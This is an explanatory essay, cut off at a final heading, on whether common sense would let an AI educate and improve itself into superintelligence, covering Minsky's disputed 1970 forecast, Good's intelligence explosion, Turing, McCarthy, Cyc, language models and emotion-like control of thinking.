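# Would human-level common sense lead to rapid self-improvement and superintelligence?

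## The claim that average human intelligence would be enough

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, and several of its founders expected that a machine would, at some level of ability, start improving itself and surpass humans. They disagreed about what that level was. One view is that common sense would be enough, meaning the everyday knowledge most adults share about objects, people and events, and the reasoning skills to apply it. The best-known version of this view appeared in the American magazine *Life* in November 1970, in Brad Darrach's article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *Shaky, the first electronic person* quoted Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the founders of AI research, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. The machine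 would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

Darrach asked other AI researchers about the prediction. Many thought the dates were wishful and said it would take fifteen years, but all of them, by Darrach's account, expected such a machine to come. Minsky's quoted words concern only learning. The idea of machines that make better machines comes later in the article, from the staff of Project MAC, Minsky's laboratory at MIT. They reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would lead fairly soon to one able to design and build a machine far more intelligent than itself, and so on without end. Actual work was far from this. That autumn Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert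 had begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to convey that Mary, who had a little lamb, did not have it for lunch.

### The disputed quotation

Minsky denied having made the prediction. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) collected the evidence while studying old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. Pamela McCorduck mentions a long rebuttal by Minsky in her history of AI, and Daniel Crevier mentions a letter denouncing the article in his. In an interview published in a 1997 book, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser did not find the rebuttal, and listed whether anyone still had a copy as an open question.

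There are other reasons to doubt Darrach's reporting. Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the robot project, told McCorduck that the team had demonstrated nothing for Darrach because it was changing computer systems at the time, yet Darrach described hurrying after the robot down a corridor. Raphael also complained of quotations that were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach misspelt the name of the robot, Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that with the right devices the robot could explore the moon for months unaided. According to Crevier, it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

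Minsky's own memory is also open to doubt. In the 1997 interview he recalled having shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of AI, that an intelligent system would take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no sign of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, and Minsky's recorded statements from before 1970 are more hopeful. In 1961 he thought that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Minsky was therefore optimistic, but the three to eight years, and the leap from average to genius in a few months, come only from Darrach, which is too little evidence to attribute the forecast to Minsky. Minsky did, however, publish two versions of the reasoning behind it.

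### What Minsky wrote in 1966 and 1982

In September 1966, Minsky wrote in *Scientific American* about self-improvement, in which a system changes its own program or builds a successor to perform better. This differs from learning, since a person who learns French gains knowledge but does not redesign their brain. Minsky wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had "a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process" and could tell when a change was an improvement. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprinted the passage fifty years later.

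A program needs a model of its own workings to identify which part to alter, since most blind changes to a program break it. It must also be able to recognise an improvement in order to select which changes to keep. Minsky saw no reason in principle why a machine could not meet both conditions, but he judged the programs of 1966 "not quite smart enough" because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

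Minsky's two conditions do not include a date or the intelligence of an average human being. Either those conditions or common sense can be present without the other. Most adults have common sense but no working model of themselves, since they hold conversations all day without knowing how their brains produce a sentence. A narrow program that times its own searches and keeps the faster method meets Minsky's conditions to a small degree but has no common sense. The 1970 prediction therefore needs some reason to think that a machine with an ordinary person's understanding would also understand its own program.

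In his 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky argued that people have very poor insight into their own minds and mostly guess at what goes on there. Engineers could give a machine better channels for observing its own mechanisms. The hard part would be enabling the machine to understand what it observed, which Minsky wrote would require common sense. On this account, common sense lets a machine use a self-model once someone has built the channels that supply it.

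The same essay also contains the closest thing to an argument that average intelligence is enough. Minsky claimed that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers. In his account, geniuses differ in degree, learning more and deeper skills and managing them better, and the simplest explanation is that they have found better ways to learn. He imagined a child spooning sand into a pail who happens to become interested in how the pail-filling improves, and not only in the full pail. Each better way of learning would help the child find another, and the result could be "exponential learning growth". If genius arises this way, a machine that learned to learn better might improve in the same way.

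This is a conjecture about people, and Minsky offered no data for it. An obvious objection is that billions of people have common sense, yet hardly any of them improve themselves rapidly. Minsky replied that few children pursue learning how to learn because it brings no immediate benefit. He added that evolution may have weeded out the genes that favour it, since perhaps no culture could survive if each of its members found some wildly different way to think. These replies may well be right, but they weaken the claim. If common sense usually fails to start the process in people, something more is needed. Minsky said that the ordinary person's abilities have to be "better balanced and more fiercely motivated". A builder would have to put that balance and motivation into the machine, or they would have to arise there by luck.

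Minsky's essay also gives a reason why common sense could look like the main obstacle. In 1961 James Slagle's program solved calculus problems well enough for an A on an MIT exam, using only about a hundred facts. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program, which stacked and rearranged children's blocks, needed about a thousand pieces of knowledge, of more varied kinds, and more ways for its parts to interrupt and check one another. If expertise is easier to program than common sense, a machine with common sense might be expected to acquire expertise soon. But Slagle's hundred facts were easy to supply because people had already discovered them and a programmer had put them in. Minsky made a similar point about Galileo, who saw the need for calculus but could not invent it, though any student can now learn it. To go beyond human knowledge, a machine would have to make such discoveries itself.

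### Good's argument starts higher up

The classic argument for runaway self-improvement comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected people to build the first such machine and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. The reasoning takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
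2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

The first two statements support the third, but the fourth needs another premise. Each new machine must be good enough at design to produce a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the machines' ability to find improvements must grow at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement whose pace accelerates until machines far surpass people. Later writers built growth models to study whether the pace would accelerate. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow,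 but he did not supply the missing premise.

Good's argument also has a smaller gap. He compared the machine with any one man, however clever, but large groups of people design computers, with factories and suppliers behind them. A machine could therefore surpass every individual engineer without surpassing the whole industry. However, Good defined the machine as *far* ahead of any one man, and many copies of it could work together, so this gap probably doesn't defeat his argument.

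Good's argument begins with an ultraintelligent machine, which is close to what writers now call superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The 1970 prediction begins with a machine as intelligent as an average person. If "average human" replaces "ultraintelligent" in Good's first statement, the third no longer follows, because an average human cannot design AI systems. Before Good's argument can start, the machine in the *Life* version has to turn itself from the equivalent of an ordinary adult into a better AI designer than the people who built it, and nothing Good wrote in 1965 covers that stage.

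Good sketched a route to a self-improving machine in 1962, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He proposed starting with a machine that had only a small lizard's potential for intelligence. The equivalent of a human baby would cost many times as much, and that of "the baby Newton and better" only a little more again. People would school this machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a bigger successor that made much better use of its parts. The plan aims at Newton's talent, which is well above average, and relies on human teachers, who also give the machine the self-model that Minsky would ask for four years later. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. By 1970 his guess for an ultraintelligent machine had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. The missed dates show that the first machine was harder to build than Good thought, but they don't show what would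 follow once it existed.

The idea of a threshold is older than either man's version of it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann argued that machines below a certain critical size can build only simpler machines, while above that size each can build others more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". He was discussing complexity and did not say how intelligent such a machine would be, so the 1970 prediction is in effect a guess about where the threshold lies.

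Von Neumann also used the word "singularity", in a conversation about technical progress so fast that human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, linked the word to machines. He argued that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and that without it people would only have more technology than they could absorb. In that sense, the singularity is the break in human history that people expect an intelligence explosion to cause.

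### What the claim needs

The claim is worth testing only if it means that common sense is enough on its own. Almost everyone would grant that a machine with common sense might lead to something much better if it also had a team of good engineers and a great deal of new hardware. "On its own" rules out three kinds of help. Nobody gives the machine a separate skill in AI research, though it may acquire one by its own efforts. Nobody adds computing power beyond what it starts with. Nobody teaches it, corrects its work or runs its experiments, though it may read what people have already written.

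Speed complicates this claim. Good believed that computers would probably pulse about a million times as fast as the brain. That figure describes the speed of components, not of whole thoughts, but even a machine that thought only a thousand times as fast as a person would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours. It would understand only as much as an average person but could get far more done. Such a machine would still be a fair test of the claim, provided that its speed came from the computer it first ran on. But if speed turned out to matter most, common sense would deserve less of the credit for the result.

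"Rapid" means within months or a few years. In the *Life* quotation, the machine reaches genius level in a few months and surpasses it within a few more. The prediction does not describe a rise over several decades, which would also change the world but would give people time to study each new machine before the next one arrived.

On these terms, the claim requires five things to all be true. A reader who gave each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. If any of them is false, an intelligence explosion could still happen in another way, such as the one Good described in 1965, but common sense alone would not have been enough to start it.

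1. **The machine learns by itself.** It has to get from everyday knowledge to expert knowledge of programming and AI without a teacher. Darrach noted in 1970 that no program could yet browse through a book and grow as it went, as a person does.
2. **It manages its own thinking.** It must choose what to study, notice when a method is failing, and keep at a long task. Minsky thought that a robot ought not to start a project without knowing itself well enough to be fairly sure of staying "interested" until the end.
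3. **It improves its own program.** Here Minsky's conditions of 1966 apply: a model of its own workings, and the ability to tell an improvement from a mere change.
4. **It does so well enough to matter.** A machine that contributes as much as one more junior programmer leaves the pace of AI research about where it was. Its changes must also make it better at finding further changes, and a program that only gets faster at chess does not qualify.
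5. **No outside limit slows it down.** Experiments take time and chips take factories, and the easy improvements may run out first. If such obstacles grow faster than the machine's ability to overcome them, it may go on improving for a long while without ever taking off.

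## Whether common sense lets a machine educate itself

The claim that common sense would lead to rapid self-improvement depends on a machine being able to learn by itself. People learn a lot from books, but only because they already know many things that books don't explain. Several early researchers concluded that a machine would need the same background before it could learn alone. Some wanted to teach it this background the way adults teach a child, while others wanted to write the background down and enter it into the machine.

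### Turing's child machine

The teaching plan comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need fifty years to write one, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make it easy to imitate.

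The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness need not wait for a lucky mutation. Teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, traces the idea to a 1948 paper by Turing. He also points out that Turing's 3,000 programmer-years is tiny compared with the work that goes into many software systems today.

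Turing saw that a machine could not be taught by rewards and punishments alone. If the teacher has no other way to communicate with the pupil, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher therefore also needs a language for giving the machine facts and orders.

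Such a machine has a teacher throughout, so it would not satisfy the claim. Turing also gave a reason to doubt that an average mind would improve rapidly on its own. He thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into them prompts, on average, less than one idea in reply. He compared them to a pile of uranium below the critical size, where a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a larger pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Similarly, he thought that in a fairly small proportion of minds, one idea can grow into a whole theory.

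If each idea prompts *r* others on average and *r* is below 1, the original idea and all its descendants add up to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) ideas, which is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the expected total has no limit. Turing admitted that this was a recitation "tending to produce belief", not an argument. But if he was right about people, a machine with an average mind would have an *r* below 1.

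### McCarthy's Advice Taker

John McCarthy thought a machine had to be able to take in facts before it could learn from experience. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), written for a December 1958 conference, described the Advice Taker, a program he planned to design with Minsky. McCarthy started from a draughts program by Arthur Samuel that improved by adjusting the weight it gave to each feature of a position. Good players also know an abstract principle called the opposition, and McCarthy saw no way for any existing or proposed learning scheme to discover it. A program can learn only what it can represent. Random low-level changes would not help much either, and McCarthy compared them to mutations in a set of blueprints, which would usually produce a wart or parts that failed to meet.

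He therefore wanted a program that people could improve by making statements to it, without knowing how it worked inside. In his definition, a program has common sense if it draws, unprompted, a wide enough range of immediate conclusions from what it already knows and what people tell it. His example was a man who is at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program's memory holds a few facts that any adult in his position would know, in a form such as *at(desk, home)* and *at(airport, county)*. It also holds general rules, for instance that if one thing is at a second and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third. The program reasons roughly as follows:

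1. The desk and the car are both at home, and people can walk around at home, so the man can walk from the desk to the car.
2. Home and the airport are both in the county, and people can drive around the county, so once he is in the car he can drive to the airport.
3. Walking to the car puts him at the car, and driving to the airport puts him at the airport, so doing one after the other takes him from the desk to the airport.
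4. He wants to be at the airport, so he should walk to the car.

The final conclusion is an instruction, and the program carries it out. Nobody has written a procedure for getting to airports. If the car were somewhere else, a user would only have to change one fact.

McCarthy left open the large problem of how the program would find the dozen or so relevant facts among everything it knew. Applying the rules to its whole memory would take too long. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said that the paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, which I. J. Good had recently proposed. Bar-Hillel asked whether it might be cheaper to call a taxi. He also objected that "at" does not carry over from one thing to the next if it means "close to", because then everything would be close to everything else.

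The taxi example is a serious difficulty because everyday conclusions hold only until new facts overturn them. McCarthy (1983) gave another example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. If you know that a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a ride. You drop the idea when you hear that the car is at the garage, and take it up again when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. Ordinary logic cannot handle these changes, since a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. By 1983 researchers had devised formal methods that let a program withdraw its conclusions.

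The same lecture contains perhaps the best early case for putting common sense first. Mycin, a program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, did about as well as specialists in tests. McCarthy pointed out that if a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, Mycin would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died long before. Mycin could not represent death, doctors, or even patients as things to compare with one another, and McCarthy thought this would make it hard to modify Mycin to learn from experience. A program could evidently have expertise without common sense, but it could not do much to extend that expertise by itself.

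### The silent piggy bank

Minsky's version of the argument concerns reading. His example in *Part VI. Common Sense* (2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, is a story like those in a young child's reading book. Most of what a reader understands from the story is not stated in the text.

| What the story states | What the reader adds |
|---|---|
| Jack has invited Mary to his party. | It is probably his birthday, so Mary needs a present. |
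| She wonders if he would like a kite. | A present should please the person who gets it, and a kite costs money. |
| She shakes her piggy bank. | She keeps coins in it and wants to know if there are any. |
| It makes no sound. | Coins would have rattled, so the bank is empty and she cannot pay for the kite. |

Minsky argued that because everyone knows these things, hardly anyone writes them down. A program that searched the Web would find more facts than any person could learn, but not the ones it needed to understand the rest. It could not get common sense by reading, because it would need common sense to understand what it read. Minsky did see some progress in Open Mind Common Sense, a project that gathered everyday facts from many Web users.

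Minsky thought machines lacked a large but finite amount of knowledge. A person knows thousands of words, each linked to perhaps a thousand other items, and hundreds of facts about each of thousands of common objects. In social life, a person may know thousands of things about tens of people, hundreds about hundreds of people, and tens about a thousand. From figures like these, he guessed that each important area of life involves about a million items. It is easy to think of a dozen such areas but hard to think of a hundred, so a machine might need only "a few dozen millions" of items. This estimate is very rough, and his own figures for social life seem to add up to far less than a million. In a later interview with Discover magazine, he put the total at perhaps 50 million.

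Minsky supported the estimate with work by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who concluded in 1986 that nobody in his studies learned faster than about two bits per second over any long stretch, whether the material was pictures, words or music. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. At that rate, a person who learned without a break for 63 years would take in about 4 billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. If common sense has 40 million items, that is 100 bits for each. By another estimate that Minsky cites, text carries about six bits per word, so each item would be as long as a longish sentence. The two estimates agree fairly well, though neither covers visual and manual skills, which Minsky admitted nobody could measure.

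Minsky did not think a list of facts would be enough. Without links from each fact to the goals it serves, a machine can't determine when to use it. In the Discover interview, he gave the example of a program that contains the fact that people don't like to get wet in the rain but can't explain why the same people take showers.

### Cyc, the attempt to type it in

If common sense consists of tens of millions of items, a large team could in principle enter them all by hand. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began this work in 1984 with a project called Cyc, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He had already written two programs that made discoveries for a while and then stalled, and he blamed their small stock of starting knowledge. A program that knows little learns slowly, so its knowledge stays limited. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, 1987) compares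 such programs to a campfire that is too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze.

Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence. They entered the facts it stated and, more importantly, what each writer had assumed readers knew. For example, a sentence about using coke to turn ore into metal implies that coke and ore are worth less than metal. The team then generalized this as far as they could, to the rule that the products of a commercial process are worth more than what goes into it. Other examples in Lenat (1995) include that nobody can remember events that have not happened yet, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

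Cyc's inference programs combined such statements to reach new ones. Stephen Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, thinks Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised this approach. One of Lenat's test cases was a pair of sentences reporting that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened. A program that understood them should be able to answer whether Wellington outlived Napoleon. It would have to infer that he did from two everyday facts: a death saddens people only after it has happened, and only the living feel sad.

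Lenat and Feigenbaum divided the work into three stages, with about ten years for each:

1. People enter a broad base of knowledge by hand, at a roughly steady rate.
2. Once the program knows enough, it learns faster by reading and talking to people than by hand entry.
3. When it reaches the limit of what people know, it does research of its own.

They described the evidence that expert performance depends on specific knowledge as overwhelming, the basis for the three stages as moderate, and the evidence that all this could happen before 2000 as only "suggestive".

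In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) gave a more exact date. He reported that Cyc had about half a million entries and expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. Around then, he predicted, it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly by itself and from online texts, and he jokingly named 1 September 1994 as the day. Encouragingly, each new fact was taking less work to enter than the one before.

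The date passed, and the estimated number of rules grew. In *CYC-O*, an interview from the 1990s, WIRED asked Lenat why the number he thought necessary had risen from one million to two and then to four. He answered that his team had badly underestimated how ambiguous people are, and that another 20 to 40 million items had to be added over the next decade. Other groups found it just as hard to make machines read. In 2007, *Learning by Reading* still described a prototype, at a time when programs could extract only a limited form of meaning from sentences.

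By 2016 a company called Lucid was selling Cyc's abilities to businesses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies and gave reasons for its choices. The developers had to add new information to Cyc and build a new way for doctors to ask it questions. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the most thorough retrospective, concludes that the project failed and that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

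| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size | under 1 million frames (1987), then about 50 million entries (1989) | about 30 million assertions |
| Labour | about 200 person-years | about 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
| Learning mainly by reading | from 1994 | never |

Cyc ended up with about as many items as Minsky thought a person has, though the sizes are not strictly comparable because a frame records one concept and can hold many facts. Cyc did not begin to educate itself. One can still argue that it never had common sense, only a long list of sentences about it, in which case its failure is weak evidence about a machine that does have common sense. But the failure does count against Lenat and Feigenbaum's assumption that knowledge was the bottleneck and that intelligence needed no control methods beyond those researchers already understood. The wish for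 something like Cyc has survived. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 32 authors, describes a comprehensive store of knowledge as a goal that AI researchers still hold.

### Language models read first

Large neural networks eventually worked, though both Minsky and Lenat had dismissed them. Lenat and Feigenbaum included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of idle wishes for an elegant shortcut. Minsky expected very large neural networks, and machines that gather huge libraries of statistics, to "never develop much cleverness". He argued that such systems store everything as numbers, and that without higher levels that reflect on their own thinking, they could not represent the concepts needed to understand what the numbers mean.

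A language model starts with no knowledge. During training, a computer gives it a stretch of text and compares its prediction of the next word with the word the writer used. The computer then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the writer's word more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No one enters facts about piggy banks, but after a sentence about a silent piggy bank, writers tend to mention a disappointed child, a loan from a parent or a home-made present. A model will predict those words better if its numbers somehow capture that silence means no coins.

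Minsky was right that people seldom write such facts down, but he overlooked how often they rely on them when deciding what to write next. Over billions of pages, this leaves enough traces for a program to recover much of what the writers took for granted. Today's models easily explain Mary's problem and do well on most written tests of common sense. Philosophers still debate Minsky's objection about what the numbers mean, but he was wrong about what such systems would be able to do.

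This kind of training also avoids the difficulty Turing had with rewards. A reward or punishment gives the pupil at most one bit of information, whereas a word of text can carry about six, and nobody has to mark the work because the text already contains the answer. But the method is wasteful. At six bits per word, Landauer's limit means a person can learn the equivalent of fewer than 700 million words in a lifetime, while developers train their largest models on trillions.

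A language model gets most of its common sense in the main stage of training, where it has no teacher in the ordinary sense, though engineers choose the texts and start and stop the process. Afterwards they usually train the model further on examples that people have written and answers that people have rated. The model's parameters normally stay fixed once training is over. It can still pick up a new task from a few examples, as Lenat's rule that knowledge speeds up learning would suggest, but it retains what it learned only while the examples are in its input, unless someone trains it again or it keeps notes.

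Minsky and Lenat both expected machines to gain common sense first, which would make reading possible, and then expertise. Language models instead acquire common sense and expertise from the same reading at about the same time, so a model that can follow a children's story can usually also write a program. This matters for the 1970 prediction because nobody has been able to watch a machine with an average adult's understanding, and nothing more, set out to educate itself. Machines also did not need common sense to start learning from books, since they could acquire it as they read.

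### Absorbing knowledge and producing it

Reading can teach a machine what people have written, but does not by itself take it further. A model trained on every medical text up to a certain year would absorb what doctors knew then, along with their mistaken beliefs. Training to predict text rewards repeating a common mistake as much as repeating a truth. Lenat and Feigenbaum foresaw this limit. In their graph of learning rates, learning by reading speeds up until the program reaches the frontier of human knowledge, where "there is no one to tell you the next piece". After that, the program can learn only by discovery. They added that nobody would know whether discovery speeds up or slows down until a program had crossed the frontier.

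To produce knowledge, a machine needs a way to find out which of its new ideas are right. In medicine this usually means an experiment. Lenat and Feigenbaum observed that a million people working on cancer would not find a cure in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine which ones to do next. In mathematics a proof is enough, a programmer can run a program to see if it works, and the rules of a game determine who has won. A machine can do such checks on a computer, so in these fields it can keep learning after it has read everything in the library.

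Absorbing knowledge may be enough for the first step of the claim, in which the machine becomes an expert in programming and AI. People have published a vast number of textbooks, papers and working programs in both fields. But some expertise is never written down. Minsky once asked a fellow professor how a lecture had gone, and the man said it had gone badly because he couldn't remember which concepts were hard. The builders of expert systems such as Mycin had the same trouble, and got many of their rules only when an expert saw the program make a mistake and corrected it. A model can still learn part of this unwritten skill the way it learns common sense, from traces in what experts write, and it can learn more by writing programs and seeing which of them fail. Machines have largely managed the first step, though not by the route the founders expected.

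One reply is that a machine might not need to discover anything to surpass people. Most intellectual work consists of applying what somebody already knows: a doctor recognises a disease, a lawyer finds the relevant precedent, an engineer picks a suitable alloy. A machine that had absorbed the expertise of every profession, forgot none of it and worked a thousand times as fast as a person would beat any individual at most of this work. Landauer's limit prevents a person from learning that much, since one lifetime is too short to learn every field. Even Mycin, which had no common sense and discovered nothing, scored better than practising physicians on its narrow subject.

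This reply is strong but incomplete. Such a machine would change the world a great deal, and it would even make some discoveries by combining what it already knew. Lenat and Feigenbaum calculated that a million concepts allow about a trillion inferences from pairs. A person who considered one pair per second would need more than 31,000 years, and a machine a thousand times as fast would need about 32. But nearly all of the pairs would yield nothing useful, and the machine would still have to check the few that looked promising. A superintelligence would also have to outdo people at research, including the design of better machines, and nobody has yet written down how to do that.

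Extra speed may also do less for discovery than extra breadth. To return to Turing's comparison, if each idea in a mind prompts 0.9 more on average, one idea leads to about ten in all before the chain dies out, and thinking a thousand times faster only makes it die out sooner. Broader knowledge could raise the 0.9, because each new idea would have more old ones to combine with. A machine that had read widely in every field might therefore cross the threshold that Turing thought most people never reach. But it would do so because it knew far more than an average adult, not because it had the same common sense.

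## Emotion-like control of thinking

The second requirement of the 1970 prediction is that the machine manage its own thinking, which it would have to do even if it had read every programming textbook. Plenty of people with good common sense manage their thinking badly, so this seems to be a separate ability. Several AI researchers thought that much of this control comes from emotions in people, and that a machine would need something similar. Emotion-like control means mechanisms that interrupt thinking, change its priorities or switch its method, as fear or frustration does. A machine could have such mechanisms whether or not it felt anything.

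### Why a busy mind needs interrupts

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs did not think as people do. He argued that human thinking develops over a lifetime, starts out closely tied to feelings, and serves many motives at once. Programs of the time mostly pursued one goal. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon accepted the criticism and tried to answer the parts about feelings and motives. The paper is about people, although Simon had helped write some of the first problem-solving programs.

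Simon assumed that a mind can attend to only a few things at a time. If many parts of a mind worked at once and depended on one another, something would have to coordinate them, and it would have to handle things in sequence. He also assumed that goals form a hierarchy. To reach the 1400 block of a street, for example, a person repeatedly walks a block, crosses an intersection and checks the number. Walking a block breaks down further into left and right steps, and all these actions serve the goal of reaching the 1400 block.

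Each job in the hierarchy needs a rule for stopping. A job can end when it succeeds, when the result is good enough, when time runs out, perhaps with the best answer so far, or when a certain set of methods has failed. Simon called the last two rules impatience and discouragement. Although the names are emotional, a program needs only a clock for impatience and a list of failed methods for discouragement.

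Such a mind can handle several goals by putting them in a queue. This works if the goals together need only a small part of the available time and each one joins the queue early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin early enough to leave time to find food before starvation. But a queue fails when a waiting goal's deadline falls before the current job ends. A pedestrian who is adding up a bill when a car comes round the corner has to get out of the way before finishing the sum.

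Simon therefore added an interrupt system, a part of the mind that must keep watching for urgent needs while the main work goes on and be able to interrupt that work. He identified emotion with this mechanism. A loud noise, an empty stomach or an alarming memory can set it off, and the response may be a simple startle or a long, learned routine, such as a trained soldier's when he hears aircraft approaching. The feelings come later, from the body's arousal. Simon did not think this covered every emotion, and he mentioned the experience of listening to music as a probable exception.

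On this theory, practice should make people calmer. A beginning cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while an experienced one can usually do both. Emotion therefore matters most in sudden, unfamiliar situations. A machine educating itself from books would find nearly everything unfamiliar but would face few emergencies, so it would probably depend more on impatience and discouragement. Without them, it could use all its speed to search for a proof that does not exist.

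### Tool or side effect

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman developed Simon's idea into an argument about robots. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) point out in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* that people have many independent sources of motivation, so no single top-level goal can explain what they do. Sloman and Croucher (1981) write in *Why robots will have emotions* that when one motive is fulfilled or violated, even in imagination, this can disturb the processes that other motives have started. For example, someone who remembers an unpaid debt while writing a letter may repeatedly lose concentration.

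Sloman later summarized the conclusion by saying that an intelligent agent with limited resources and many changing motives, in a world it can't predict, needs mechanisms that "INCIDENTALLY" can generate emotional states. To feel those emotions, it would also need mechanisms for monitoring itself. Similarly, an ordinary computer running too many programs at once can end up spending most of its time switching between them. Engineers don't want this to happen, but it can happen in any machine that is able to switch between programs.

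Minsky thought that each major emotional state is a way of thinking, which a mind turns on because it helps with some kind of trouble. In his view, a designer would include such states among the machine's tools, while in Sloman's, they result from the controls the designer builds, whether or not the designer wants them. Simon's position is somewhere in between, since he thought that interruptions are mostly useful but that a stimulus does harm if it keeps interrupting the response to it. Each view fits some cases. Fear of an oncoming car is useful, but a week of dread before an exam mostly isn't. All three agreed that a mind with many goals needs such controls.

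### Critics and selectors

Minsky gives the most detailed version of these controls. Minsky (2005), in *Part VII. Thinking*, another draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, starts from the observation that people hardly notice how they think until they get stuck. The model's two main parts are a critic, which recognises a type of problem, and a selector, which turns on a way of thinking suited to it. In a talk, Minsky (2008) described the brain as some 400 different computers that would cause a traffic jam if they all ran at once. A way of thinking is then a state in which some of these computers are on and others are off.

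The cycle goes like this:

1. Thinking follows a routine until it meets an obstacle.
2. A critic gathers enough evidence that the obstacle is of its type.
3. The selector turns on the resources that suit this type of obstacle and turns off others.
4. Higher critics watch what happens and change the choice if it was a bad one.

Minsky gave five sample rules for choosing a method. Suppose that Anna, who lives alone, has to get a wardrobe up a staircase with a sharp turn in it. The rules might take her through the following attempts:

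| Rule | What Anna does |
|---|---|
| If the problem seems familiar, use an analogy. | She once got a sofa upstairs by standing it on end. The wardrobe hits the ceiling. |
| If it seems unfamiliar, describe it differently. | She stops thinking about furniture and thinks about a stiff box two metres long and a gap of 1.8 metres. |
| If it is still too difficult, divide it into parts. | She takes off the doors and shelves and carries them up. The frame still sticks at the turn. |
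| If it is too complex, replace it with a simpler problem. | She draws the frame as a flat rectangle and finds an angle that would work, but she can't hold the frame at that angle and climb. |
| If nothing else works, ask someone for help. | A neighbour holds the lower end. |

Several critics may respond at once. The staircase could seem both familiar and too complex, and the two rules then give different advice. A mind could follow the critic with the highest priority, the strongest response or the most specific advice. It could also let the critics compete in a kind of market. Minsky expected these policies to fail in harder cases, so he added higher critics. If too many critics respond, a higher critic calls for a more detailed description, and Anna gets out a tape measure. If too few respond, it calls for a more abstract description. After a series of failures, it switches to a different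 set of critics, one of which might prompt Anna to consider whether the bedroom needs a wardrobe.

The model leaves a lot unexplained. Minsky listed eighteen ways to think, including giving up and imagining how a more capable person would proceed, but he admitted that nobody had a systematic catalogue of them or of the problems they suit. He also said little about how a critic recognises that a problem is familiar. Anna needs to know quite a lot about furniture to see that a wardrobe is like a sofa in the ways that matter on a staircase, so critics and common sense depend on each other.

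### Anger, and a patient who lost it

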